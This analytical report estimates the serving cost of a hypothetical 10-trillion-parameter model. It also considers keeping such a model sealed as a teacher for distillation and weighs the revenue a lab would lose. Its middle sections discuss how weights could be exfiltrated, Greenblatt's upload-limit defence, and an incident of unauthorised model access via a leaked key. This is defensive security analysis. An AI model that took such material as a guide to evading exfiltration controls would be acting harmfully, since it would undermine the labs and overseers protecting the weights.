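chip time = 2.6×10^18 ÷ (5×10^15 × 0.6) = 867 seconds, or 0.24 chip-hours

The cost of writing a reply depends on how much memory the chips have to read:

1. Nesov assumes that the KV cache takes up 230 kilobytes per token. A request with 500,000 tokens of text, his assumed average, needs 115 gigabytes.
2. The weights fill 10 of the rack's roughly 20 terabytes, which leaves space for 87 such requests.
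3. On each pass, the chips read a request's own 115 gigabytes of cache. They also read the 10 terabytes of weights, and each request's share of that is another 115 gigabytes.
4. Because the system drafts tokens ahead, a pass yields three on average. A million tokens therefore take about 333,000 passes, in which the chips read 76.7 million gigabytes.
5. At 70% of its rated 8 terabytes per second, a chip would need 3.8 hours to read that much.

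Nesov put the rent at $3.30 per chip-hour, so a million input tokens cost $0.79 and a million output tokens cost about $12.50. Each of the 87 users would get about 60 tokens per second.

The earlier formula for sparse models gives a best batch of about 2,400 requests for this model when conversations are short. Only 87 requests fit in the rack when conversations are long, so the chips do little arithmetic during decode and spend their time reading memory. The table shows the cost after changing one assumption at a time.

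| Change | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.79 | $12.50 |
| Rent of $3.96 per chip-hour | $0.95 | $15 |
| Efficiency of 40% for input and 50% for output | $1.19 | $18 |
| One token per pass | $0.79 | $38 |
| Average request of 100,000 tokens | $0.79 | $2.50 |
| Only 20 requests in the rack | $0.79 | $34 |
| Weights stored at half a byte per parameter | $0.79 | $8.40 |
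| Twice as many active parameters | $1.59 | $18 |

Request length affects the cost more than the rent does. An ordinary chat is far shorter than 500,000 tokens, so the $12.50 figure applies to agents working through very long records. It also applies only when the rack is full. When only 20 requests share the cost of reading the weights, each output token costs almost three times as much.

The size of the cache is the weakest assumption. Nesov estimated it at 0.2 bytes per token multiplied by the square root of the number of active parameters, a compromise between existing models. Llama 3.1 405B uses about twice as much as this rule gives, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about a tenth. The output cost would double to $25 with a cache like Llama's and fall to about $1.25 with one like DeepSeek's, though Nesov thinks DeepSeek gave up some quality to make its cache so small.

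### Is this model Mythos 5?

Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about this size. He estimated that a leading lab could have used about 200,000 H100s for pretraining in late 2025, which would perform 1.3×10^27 operations in three months at 40% efficiency. He then assumed that a model of this kind learns best from 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 1.3 trillion active parameters, and that it has eight times as many parameters as it uses for each token.

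Nothing from Anthropic directly supports the guess, and Kaplan's remark that outsiders usually overestimate the company's training compute counts against it. Nesov's figure is 13 times Kaplan's limit of 10^26 operations for most Claude models of 2026, although Mythos may be an exception to that limit. Under Nesov's rules, a model trained with 10^26 operations would have about 370 billion active parameters and 3 trillion in total. Serving it on the same rack would cost about $0.23 per million input tokens and $3.90 per million output tokens.

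Anthropic's price of $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5 is well above both estimates, so it does not help in choosing between them. The calculation is useful whatever the size of Mythos 5, because it estimates the cost of serving a model several times larger than GPT-4 on hardware that labs already use.

### Measured gains

Chips cost more to rent in a rack than in separate servers. SemiAnalysis's benchmarking site, InferenceX, listed a price of $3.96 an hour on a three-year rental for a GB300 in a 72-chip rack, and Nesov compares this with $3.48 for the same chip in an eight-chip server. An operator therefore has to get at least 14% more tokens from each chip to justify the rack.

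Tests on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model suggest a larger gain, but the chip changed too. LMSYS had generated about 2,800 output tokens per second per chip on H100 servers. In June 2025 it repeated the test on a GB200 rack and reached 7,583. A GB200 reads memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100, which could account for most of that 2.7-fold improvement. Three months later LMSYS reached about 13,400 with better software and 4-bit weights for the experts.

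The tests used prompts of only 2,000 tokens and a model that already runs fairly well on groups of small servers. The rack should matter more for a model with 10 trillion parameters. By the formula above, nine eight-chip servers in a pipeline would give each user at most 17 tokens per second, compared with 83 for one rack.

### Nesov's forecasts for 2028 and 2031

Nesov applied the same method to the largest models he expects labs to train later. He assumes the power a leading lab uses for pretraining grows from 300 megawatts in late 2025 to 3 gigawatts in late 2027. He also expects larger scale-up systems to make sparser models practical.

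| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Active parameters | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Operations in pretraining | 1.3×10^27 | 2×10^28 | 2.2×10^29 |
| Serving hardware | One GB300 rack | Four Kyber racks | Three groups of eight Kyber racks with Feynman chips |
| Cost per million input tokens | $0.79 | $2.50 | $12.30 |
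| Cost per million output tokens | $12.50 | $46 | $67 |

A shortage of text makes the later models larger. Nesov assumes that labs have 200 trillion unique tokens to train on, while the 2028 model would ideally learn from 900 trillion. He splits the shortfall evenly between repeating the text and enlarging the model, so the lab trains on its text about twice and makes the model about twice as large as it would with unlimited text.

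The output cost rises only fivefold between 2026 and 2031, although active parameters increase 37-fold. Under Nesov's rule, the cache grows with the square root of the active parameters, so it becomes only six times larger. Newer chips also read memory faster, and the larger systems leave enough space for many requests to share the weights.

Nesov calculates that a lab could keep a 70% gross margin while charging $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens for the 2028 model, and $30 and $150 for the 2031 model. For comparison, OpenAI charged $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. Nesov thinks distilled models have a place in the cheaper tiers but concludes that labs have no technical or economic reason to avoid serving their largest models.

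The forecast for 2028 depends on hardware that may not arrive in the form Nesov assumed. Four Kyber racks with 110 terabytes each could hold the model's 240 terabytes of weights and leave space for the cache, but with 55 terabytes each they could hold the weights only if the lab stored them at half a byte per parameter. Nesov allows for a Kyber delay and expects a substitute by the end of 2028, such as Google's TPU 8i, a later Amazon chip or a pair of linked AMD racks. A TPU 8i pod would hold the weights with 55 terabytes to spare, but Nesov thinks that in 2027 perhaps only Google could depend on it for a flagship model.

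He also assumes that a gigawatt of computing capacity will rent for the same amount in 2028 as in 2026. But the chips may cost more than he expects. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that covers most of 2027.

If Nesov has overestimated training compute, as Kaplan's remark suggests, the largest models will be smaller than he forecasts. They would also be cheaper to serve, so the error would weaken his forecast of size but not his conclusion about cost.

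### Whether size still pays

Lockwood doubts that labs should build very large models. His main evidence is GPT-4.5, which disappointed its users although Microsoft had built a very large supercomputer to train it. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Lockwood infers was trained on a smaller and older machine, impressed people far more. He concludes that labs now make progress through better methods, and that companies are still finishing giant training clusters mostly because they committed to them years earlier.

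Training a very large model is also hard on the people who do it. The chips are often new and fail in unfamiliar ways, so engineers have to watch the run day and night for weeks or months. A run can go wrong badly enough to waste weeks of work. Lockwood looked at about two dozen recent training runs and found that developers seemed to prefer training medium-sized models for hours or days. He does not name the developers, and a sample of that size may include few of the largest runs at leading labs.

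Lockwood's argument is strongest on the benefit of size, which Nesov's arithmetic does not address. Kaplan's figures on training compute give this part some support. The argument about serving costs is weaker because Lockwood bases it on a model spread over 15 eight-chip servers, and larger systems remove much of the problem of using so many servers. Customers have also paid for Fable 5 and its successors, although size may not be why these models are better.

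Larger memory does not reduce the cost of active parameters, because an input token takes the same arithmetic in a rack as in a small server. Nesov notes that about 98% of the tokens that leading models process through the marketplace OpenRouter are input. Many of these come from a stored cache and need little new arithmetic, but a lab's cost for the rest is proportional to the model's active parameters.

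A small model is still cheaper to serve on the new hardware. Under Nesov's assumptions, a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, would cost about $0.06 per million input tokens and $1.80 per million output tokens on the same GB300 rack. The 10-trillion-parameter model costs 13 times as much for input and seven times as much for output. A lab could serve the large model at a reasonable price and still save a great deal by moving customers to the small one.

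The saving matters most when chips are scarce. The price of renting a GB300 on a multi-year contract rose from about $3.30 an hour in late 2025 to $3.96 in 2026, even as NVIDIA prepared the chip's replacement. Nesov estimates that Anthropic and Google have paid SpaceX 2.6 to 4 times the normal long-term price for computing time. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, about a sixth of NVIDIA's revenue, so most of the chips available to labs will be older ones for some time. NVIDIA has signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to increase the supply of substrates, the bases that chips sit on.

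A lab that wanted to run 100,000 agents at once, each with 500,000 tokens of text, would need about 1,150 GB300 racks for the large model's output alone. Those racks hold about 83,000 chips, which would rent for about $2.4 billion a year at $3.30 per chip per hour. The small model could serve the same agents at the same speed with about 170 racks.

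## Running the teacher: copies, tokens and exposure

A sealed teacher would have no customers, but the lab would still have to run it, because a model generates training data the same way it generates replies. Its weights would be in the memory of running chips for weeks or months. Their exposure would depend on how many chips the work takes and how much data has to leave the building.

Anthropic already generates data with models that the public cannot use. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the day the company unveiled Mythos Preview, lists data generation among the tasks for which staff used the model "heavily". In August Anthropic described another internal model, Model 2, as more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model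 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models heavily, partly to generate data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

Neither report makes clear which models, if any, learned from the data. About 50 outside organisations could use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's staff used Model 2 for everyday coding.

### What a teacher supplies

The things a teacher can supply differ in how closely it has to be connected to the student.

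| What the teacher supplies | How it produces it | Where the lab can train the student |
|---|---|---|
| Written examples | Writes solutions, explanations or conversations | Anywhere |
| Rewritten documents | Reads a document and writes a new version | Anywhere |
| Grades | Reads the student's answers and scores them | Anywhere with a constant link to the teacher |
| Token probabilities | Reads text and records how likely each next token is | Anywhere in principle, but the files are very large |

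Model-written examples are often about computer code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes training text in which models answer questions about code, review it, rewrite it and translate it between programming languages. Some developers train only on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a purely synthetic dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters could answer test questions after training on this dataset alone. The same model trained on web text gave no valid answers until it had further training, and it still scored more than ten points lower.

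In rewriting, the teacher starts from an existing document. It might turn a web page into questions and answers, or explain the same material more clearly. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes this as cheaper than writing from scratch and better at covering a wide range of subjects.

If the lab trains a separate grader, grading no longer needs a constant link to the teacher. NVIDIA trained one for its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists the grader among the models anyone can download. A lab with a sealed teacher could train a grader inside the facility and send it out, but it would then have another derivative to protect.

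If the lab stores the teacher's probabilities in advance, the students need no link to the teacher. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that the teacher and students can then run on separate groups of chips. This would suit a sealed teacher well if the files of stored probabilities were smaller.

### How much text developers generate

The largest volume of synthetic text in these reports is the more than 8 trillion tokens that the data company DatologyAI generated for Trinity Large, an open model from the startup Arcee. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion of these tokens were rewritten web pages, 1 trillion were non-English text, and 800 billion were code. Arcee drew on a collection of 20 trillion tokens to train the model. If that collection included all the synthetic text, about two-fifths of it was synthetic.

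Smaller amounts can also help. When NVIDIA added synthetic legal text to the training data of a smaller Nemotron model, the model's average score on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

These developers publish much more about their data than the leading closed labs do. Anthropic's System Card for Opus 5 mentions synthetic data without giving an amount. A trillion tokens is therefore a reasonable size for an example, but a lab that relied on its teacher for most of a student's pretraining text might want ten times as much.

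### A trillion tokens in a month

Suppose the teacher is the hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters from the previous section, running on racks of 72 GB300 chips. By Nesov's estimate, it takes 3.8 chip-hours to write a million tokens. A trillion tokens is a million times as many:

chip-hours = 3.8 × 1,000,000 = 3.8 million

chips for 30 days = 3.8 million ÷ 720 hours = about 5,300

racks = 5,300 ÷ 72 = about 73

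Each rack holds all 10 terabytes of weights, so the lab would run 73 full copies of the teacher. At $3.30 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $12.5 million.

The 3.8 chip-hours figure assumes agents working with 500,000 tokens at a time. Most training documents are far shorter. Shorter texts have smaller KV caches, so more requests fit in a rack and the chips read less memory per token. The time falls in proportion to the length down to about 30,000 tokens, where arithmetic becomes the limit. Below that, a million tokens take at least 0.24 chip-hours, the same as for reading a prompt.

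The lab can also take longer to finish the job. The table shows how many racks are needed for a trillion tokens, rounded to the nearest whole rack, with a minimum of one.

| Average length of text in use | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens | 73 | 24 | 6 |
| 100,000 tokens | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 30,000 tokens or less | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A year may be too slow for a lab that replaces its models every few months. But a lab that wanted short documents could generate a trillion tokens in three months on two racks.

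Rewriting takes about twice as long per token, because the teacher also has to process the original text. Producing all 8 trillion of Trinity's synthetic tokens with this teacher would take about 3.9 million chip-hours, nearly as many as a trillion tokens of long agent work. DatologyAI presumably used much smaller models.

Discarded work raises these numbers. If the teacher writes four solutions to each problem and the lab keeps one, a trillion useful tokens of long agent work take about 290 racks for a month instead of 73. A strong teacher is most useful on hard problems, but it is also likely to fail most often on them.

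### Fewer copies than a public service

By the estimate in the previous section, a lab would need about 1,150 racks, and as many copies of the weights, to run 100,000 agents at once on this model. Those agents would write a trillion tokens every two days. Generating a trillion tokens over a month would take about a sixteenth as many racks.

The lab could reduce the number of copies further by spreading each copy over several racks. With six racks in a row, each rack holds a sixth of the weights and has more memory left for conversations. Under Nesov's assumptions, the six racks together could hold about 960 requests, compared with 522 if each rack had its own copy. Each request would run at about 43 tokens per second instead of 60, which matters little when no customer is waiting. The lab would then need about 57 racks for the month's work, which would hold nine or ten copies.

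The number of copies is an imperfect measure of exposure, because 73 copies in one locked building may be safer than ten in ten buildings. A public service usually has to spread its copies across several sites. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second such report of the year, relays the report's warning that the target for attackers grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies. A teacher needs few enough racks to fit at one site, which the lab can choose for its security rather than its distance from customers.

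### What has to leave the building

Identifying each token in a teacher's vocabulary of about 200,000 takes 18 bits, so a trillion tokens of text take up about 2.3 terabytes, less than a quarter of the 10 terabytes of weights. If the lab instead stores the 100 most likely next tokens at each position with their probabilities, using three bytes to identify each token and two for its probability, the total is 500 terabytes, or 50 times the size of the weights.

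| Output for a trillion tokens | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One two-byte grade for every 1,000 tokens | 0.002 TB | 0.02% |
| Text | 2.3 TB | 23% |
| Probabilities of 12 tokens at each position | 60 TB | 6 times |
| Probabilities of the 100 likeliest tokens | 500 TB | 50 times |
| Probabilities of all tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary | 128,000 TB | 12,800 times |

The teacher can calculate probabilities for existing text as fast as it processes a prompt, so a trillion tokens would occupy only about five racks for a month. Generating new text can take 16 times as many chips, but the output is more than 200 times smaller than the probabilities. A lab would therefore choose probabilities to limit the number of copies of the teacher, or text to limit outgoing data.

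Labs can shrink the files of probabilities by storing only the likeliest tokens at each position, since often only a few are at all likely. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping the likeliest tokens up to a total probability of 95%, with a maximum of 100 tokens per position. The files for 100 billion tokens of text came to about 15 terabytes. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 150 terabytes, still 15 times the size of the weights.

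Cutting the list short also distorts what the student learns. In the earlier example, the teacher gave tea, coffee and sand probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If the lab keeps only the first two and rescales them to sum to one, they become 0.63 and 0.37, and the file does not record how likely sand was. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, proved that when a student learns by comparing only the rescaled probabilities, the loss does not correct the total probability the student gives to the missing words. In their experiments, though, this had less practical effect than the choice of teacher and student.

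Anshumann and colleagues store a random sample instead. They draw tokens according to the teacher's probabilities and record how often each one comes up. Twenty draws from the example would give, on average, 12 teas, seven coffees and one sand, so unlikely words still appear in the right proportion. They tested this by using an 8-billion-parameter teacher to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

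| Training method | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | 2.37 |
| 50 likeliest tokens | 2.40 |
| Random sample, about 12 different tokens | 2.35 |
| All probabilities | 2.34 |

Training on the sample worked almost as well as training on the full set. Training on the 50 most likely tokens gave a worse loss than training with no teacher, but the student still did better on standard benchmarks, so it had learned something useful. At five bytes per token, storing 12 tokens at each position takes 60 terabytes. The method brings the size of the stored probabilities much closer to that of text, but the files are still six times the size of the weights. The teacher and student were also far smaller than the ones a leading lab would use.

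A more exact method, which needs even more space, is to store the teacher's final hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that its last layer turns into probabilities. Anyone with that layer can then work out every probability. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend this method and note that DeepSeek already uses it. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the list takes 8,192 bytes per position, or 8,200 terabytes for a trillion tokens. The lab would also have to send out the teacher's last layer, which is part of the weights it is trying to protect.

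### Training the student inside

The lab can avoid exporting probabilities by training the student in the same facility as the teacher. Then it only has to export the finished student. A student with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, which is less space than the trillion tokens of text.

The extra hardware is modest compared with the teacher's. The student in the earlier distillation example has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9×10^24 operations. On GB300 chips running at 40% efficiency, that is about 1.25 million chip-hours, or 24 racks for 30 days. Running the teacher over the same tokens to get its probabilities takes more, about 3.6 million chip-hours.

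The drawback is that more people and software have to enter the facility. Engineers constantly adjust training code and need to diagnose failed runs quickly, whereas a teacher that only writes text can run the same program for months. The lab would have to choose between sending out very large files and giving more staff access to the secure site.

### Upload limits

Most stolen files are small enough to leave unnoticed in ordinary traffic, but model weights are unusually large. Ryan Greenblatt (2024) proposed using their size as a defence in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If a data centre can send out less data over the model's lifetime than the weights contain, even an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot send the weights out over the network.

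Basic equipment is enough to enforce a limit of this kind. Greenblatt suggests sending all outgoing data through a single guarded cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights out quickly, with several independent devices counting the data. Incoming data does not count toward the limit, so users' prompts and the documents a teacher rewrites can enter freely.

The idea fits a teacher that writes text well, because text can be sent over a slow cable. Sending a trillion tokens over 30 days takes about 7 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. At that speed, sending 10 terabytes of weights would take more than four months. Sending the 500 terabytes of probabilities over 30 days takes about 1.5 gigabits per second, and a connection that fast could carry the weights in 14 hours.

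Greenblatt's main addition is a way to compress the text. The lab keeps a weaker model, which it can afford to lose, both inside and outside the secure data centre. The inside copy predicts each token that the strong model writes, and the cable carries only the information that the outside copy needs to correct its own prediction. The number of bits for a token is

bits = −log₂(q)

where q is the probability that the weak model gives to the token. A token that it considers 90% likely costs 0.15 bits, and one it considers 1% likely costs 6.6 bits. The better the weak model imitates the strong one, the less data has to leave. A lab with a sealed teacher would already have a suitable weak model, because an earlier derivative learned to do exactly this.

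Fabien Roger tested the compression for Greenblatt, using small open models, and got below one bit per token, compared with 18 bits uncompressed. At one bit per token, a trillion tokens take 0.13 terabytes, and Trinity's 8 trillion synthetic tokens would take only 1 terabyte. Roger had the strong model always choose its most likely token, so more varied text might compress less well.

Greenblatt designed the limit for models that serve the public, where it is much harder to apply. He estimated that if a future model with 100 terabytes of weights wrote a short book for everyone on Earth, the compressed text would take up only a tenth as much space as the weights. But this assumed compression to 0.1 bits per token, which he thought Roger's results made unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights.

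A popular service can reach the limit quickly. DeepSeek generated 168 billion tokens in a day with models whose weights take up 671 gigabytes. Uncompressed, that text would match the weights in size in less than two days. Compressed to one bit per token, it would take about a month. A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the same problem, saying that a service with a billion sessions a month sends out too much data for a strict limit. Greenblatt replied that a lab's most capable model would probably generate far less text, relative to its size, than its cheaper ones. A sealed teacher that generated a trillion tokens would produce one token for every ten of its parameters.

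A lab would also have to set the limit well below 10 terabytes, because weights can still be useful when stored in a smaller format. Kimi K3 stores each parameter in 4 bits, and at that precision the teacher's weights would be 5 terabytes. The trillion tokens of uncompressed text would then be nearly half as large as the weights, and two or three rounds of data generation would use up a lifetime limit. Compressing the text would still leave plenty of room.

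Another commenter pointed out that employees may need to download large logs and test results. Greenblatt proposed putting the employees' computers in a neighbouring building with its own limit, so that most of the data never has to travel far. The student's training could take place there too.

Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to resort to physical theft, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without such a strong guarantee. He is not a security expert and no expert had reviewed the post, so these odds are rough. They are for models that serve the public, and the case for the proposal is stronger for a teacher that only writes training data.

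Anthropic already uses a looser version. Its April report lists controls on how fast data can leave sensitive networks, which the company expects to make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. These controls limit the transfer rate rather than the lifetime total, so their value depends on someone noticing the transfer in time.

### What remains exposed

An upload limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, so the lab would still need guards, searches and strict rules about who may enter. It also doesn't stop an intruder from using the teacher where it already runs. Greenblatt considers that less serious than losing the weights, since the lab may notice and end it, but still potentially a huge problem.

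Unauthorised people have already used a restricted model without taking its weights. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key in April 2026 that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap on the day it found out. The contractors got in through a platform for collecting training data. A lab with a sealed teacher might also need such a platform if people were to check or correct the teacher's work.

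Anthropic designed its current protections to defend against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against national governments or employees with lasting access to the systems that run the weights. In August it added that no leading AI developer could yet defend against these more capable attackers. If a lab moved its best model out of public service but kept it on the same systems, the model would be exposed in fewer places, but each would be no better defended. The next section considers the extra cost of better defences.

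Sealing the teacher could also make its weights a more attractive target. Anthropic warned in its August report that as a lab makes it harder to misuse a model or copy its abilities through ordinary access, stealing the weights becomes relatively more worthwhile. A sealed teacher allows no ordinary access. However, many thieves might settle for a derivative, which would be running in far more places.

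The training data is worth stealing, because a rival could use it to train its own student. Anthropic counts an attempt to distil its models as successful if the rival collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and its model improves substantially on tests such as coding. Ten thousand transcripts of 10,000 tokens each contain 100 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the trillion in the example. As plain text they would take up about 225 megabytes, too little for any practical limit on outgoing data to stop. The lab would have to protect the data after it left the facility, wherever the student was trained.

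## What a sealed teacher would cost a lab

The financial case for sealing a lab's best model goes roughly like this:

1. Labs already sell cheaper models in place of their largest ones, because the largest are so expensive to serve.
2. A lab's largest model therefore brings in little of its revenue.
3. That model can still train derivatives inside a secured site.
4. Sealing it there would therefore cost the lab little.

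The closest thing to a public proposal appeared in November 2026, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as business, science and mathematics.

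OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it trained and used its own models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

An internal-only model is not necessarily a sealed teacher, because hundreds or thousands of employees may use it from ordinary office computers, as Anthropic's staff do with Model 2. Model 2 is also weak evidence of a policy of withholding models. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and its August report described Model 2 as a smaller step up than Mythos had been. The employees also feared losing control of the models more than having them stolen.

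### How much revenue depends on the largest model

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 partly because of its cost, and after the Mythos leak, *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* guessed that cost was partly delaying that model's release. But Anthropic went on to sell Fable 5, and it sells its cheaper Opus models alongside the Fable line. A lab can save money by offering a cheaper model while still selling the expensive one.

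Anthropic has not published its revenue by model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports a figure from the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of revenue. That group included both Fable and the newer Opus models, so the figure does not show how much the largest model earns. The 80% share shows that customers move to new models quickly, so a lab with a sealed teacher would have to keep releasing new derivatives.

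### Revenue per dollar of chip time

When chips are scarce, a lab earns the most by giving them to the model that brings in the most revenue per dollar of chip time. Nesov estimated this ratio for two of Anthropic's models. He assumed Mythos 5 was the 10-trillion-parameter model from his cost calculation, which costs $0.79 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens to serve. He guessed that Opus 4.8 has 3 trillion parameters, 650 billion of them active, and costs $0.57 and $9 to serve on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips.

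Nesov assumed that 98% of the tokens customers pay for are input, and that between 80% and 95% of the input comes from a stored cache. Customers paid a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, which he treated as free to serve. If the cached share is 80%, then 100 million tokens consist of 19.6 million new input tokens, 78.4 million cached ones and 2 million output tokens. For Mythos 5,

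revenue = 19.6 × $10 + 78.4 × $1 + 2 × $50 = $374

cost = 19.6 × $0.79 + 2 × $12.50 = $40.50

revenue per dollar of chip time = 374 ÷ 40.5 = about 9.2

With 95% of the input cached, the result is 8.3. The same method gives 5.8 to 6.4 for Opus 4.8.

Prices have fallen since then. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Mythos 5 did, which lowers the range to 6.6 to 7.4 if the serving cost has not changed. Anthropic has also cut its price for cached tokens. The last row of the table assumes a price of $0.20 per million cached tokens for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. That is Opus 5.5's price, and it is the same proportion of the input price as Fable 5.1's cached-token price was.

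| Prices used | Revenue per dollar, larger model | Revenue per dollar, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | 8.3–9.2 | 5.8–6.4 |
| 20% lower for every kind of token | 6.6–7.4 | 4.6–5.1 |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, with cheaper cached tokens | 4.8–6.2 | 3.8–4.6 |

If these guesses are right, a lab that is short of chips should sell the larger model first, as long as customers will pay the higher price. Sealing the model would take away the lab's best use of its chips. Flat-fee subscriptions are an exception, because they bring in no extra revenue.

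The larger model's advantage could easily be an artefact of the guesses. Nesov also considered an Opus 4.8 with 400 billion active parameters, close to his later guess of 450 billion. At that size, it would earn about 7.5 to 9 times its serving cost, nearly the same as Mythos 5. The advantage would return if Mythos 5 is also smaller than he guessed. The larger model therefore probably earns at least about as much per dollar of chip time as the smaller one.

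### Checking the margins

Nesov's original figures imply gross margins of 88–89% for Mythos 5 and 83–84% for Opus 4.8. SemiAnalysis, which he cites, estimated Anthropic's margin at over 80% for Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and over 85% for the whole API in July. The agreement gives his figures some support, but SemiAnalysis may have worked from similar guesses about Anthropic's chips.

Anthropic's accounts combine the cost of serving customers with the cost of research. The table's second-quarter figures come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), its first-half figures from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), and its third-quarter figures from the research firm Sacra.

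| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Spending on computing | Share of revenue left after computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 45% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% |
| Third quarter | about $17 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% |

Even if Anthropic had used all its chips to serve customers in the second quarter, it would have kept about half its revenue after paying for computing. The margin on serving alone must be higher, because part of the computing spending went to training and research. At Nesov's original rates, serving would have cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion of the $5.6 billion spent on computing, if all the revenue had come from the API. The totals are consistent with that estimate, but also with a much lower margin. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter by Palazzolo, gives a figure in its title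 that is close to Nesov's, but a margin that high can't include all of Anthropic's computing costs.

Estimates for whole companies are much lower. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin at about 30% during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, and notes that Anthropic projected about 40% in December 2025. Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving costs, and excluding those costs would raise its margin to around 60%. Nesov's figures cover only customers who pay by the token, so they don't apply to a lab's whole business.

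### A worked example

Suppose a lab has $50 billion in annual revenue, somewhat less than Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and its largest model brings in a fifth of it. The lab seals that model. Customers move 70% of their use of it to a cheaper model at half the price, and take the rest to competitors. The lost revenue is

loss = R × s × (1 − k × f)

where R is total revenue, s is the largest model's share of it, k is the share of use that stays with the lab, and f is the cheaper model's price as a fraction of the larger one's. So

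loss = $50 billion × 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = $6.5 billion

The lab would lose $6.5 billion, or 13% of its revenue. Customers who leave account for $3 billion of the loss, and those who stay but pay half as much account for $3.5 billion. The loss depends mostly on how much the lab was earning from its largest model.

| Largest model's share of revenue | 50% of its use stays | 70% stays | 90% stays |
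|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 billion | $3.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 20% | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 40% | $15 billion | $13 billion | $11 billion |

The calculation assumes that customers use as many tokens with the cheaper model as with the larger one. If the cheaper model needs more attempts per task, they might spend more than half of what they would have spent on the larger one. The lab could also lose customers who had never used its largest model. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and investors by showing that a lab is making progress.

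Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). At that margin, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would make $5.5 billion. Losing $6.5 billion in sales would wipe out that profit if its costs stayed the same.

### What the lab does with the freed chips

The lab could reduce the loss by reusing the chips that had been serving its largest model. Suppose sales are 5.5 times chip costs for the larger model and 4.2 times for the cheaper one, the midpoints of the ranges for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Serving the larger model's $10 billion in sales then takes $1.8 billion of chip time. Serving the customers who move to the cheaper model takes $0.8 billion, which leaves about $1 billion of chip time for other uses.

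| Use of the spare chips | Amount recovered | Remaining loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| They stand idle | nothing | $6.5 billion |
| The lab stops renting them | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Half of them serve new customers with the cheaper model | $2.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| They replace emergency rentals at 2.6 to 4 times the normal price | $2.6–3.9 billion | $2.6–3.9 billion |
| All of them serve new customers with the cheaper model | $4.1 billion | $2.4 billion |

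A lab may have to keep paying for rented chips even if it stops using them. Anthropic's filing lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that 70% of that amount is non-cancelable.

Anthropic could probably have found a use for spare chips easily in 2026. Sacra reports that the company blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Chips freed from its largest model could have replaced some of that computing.

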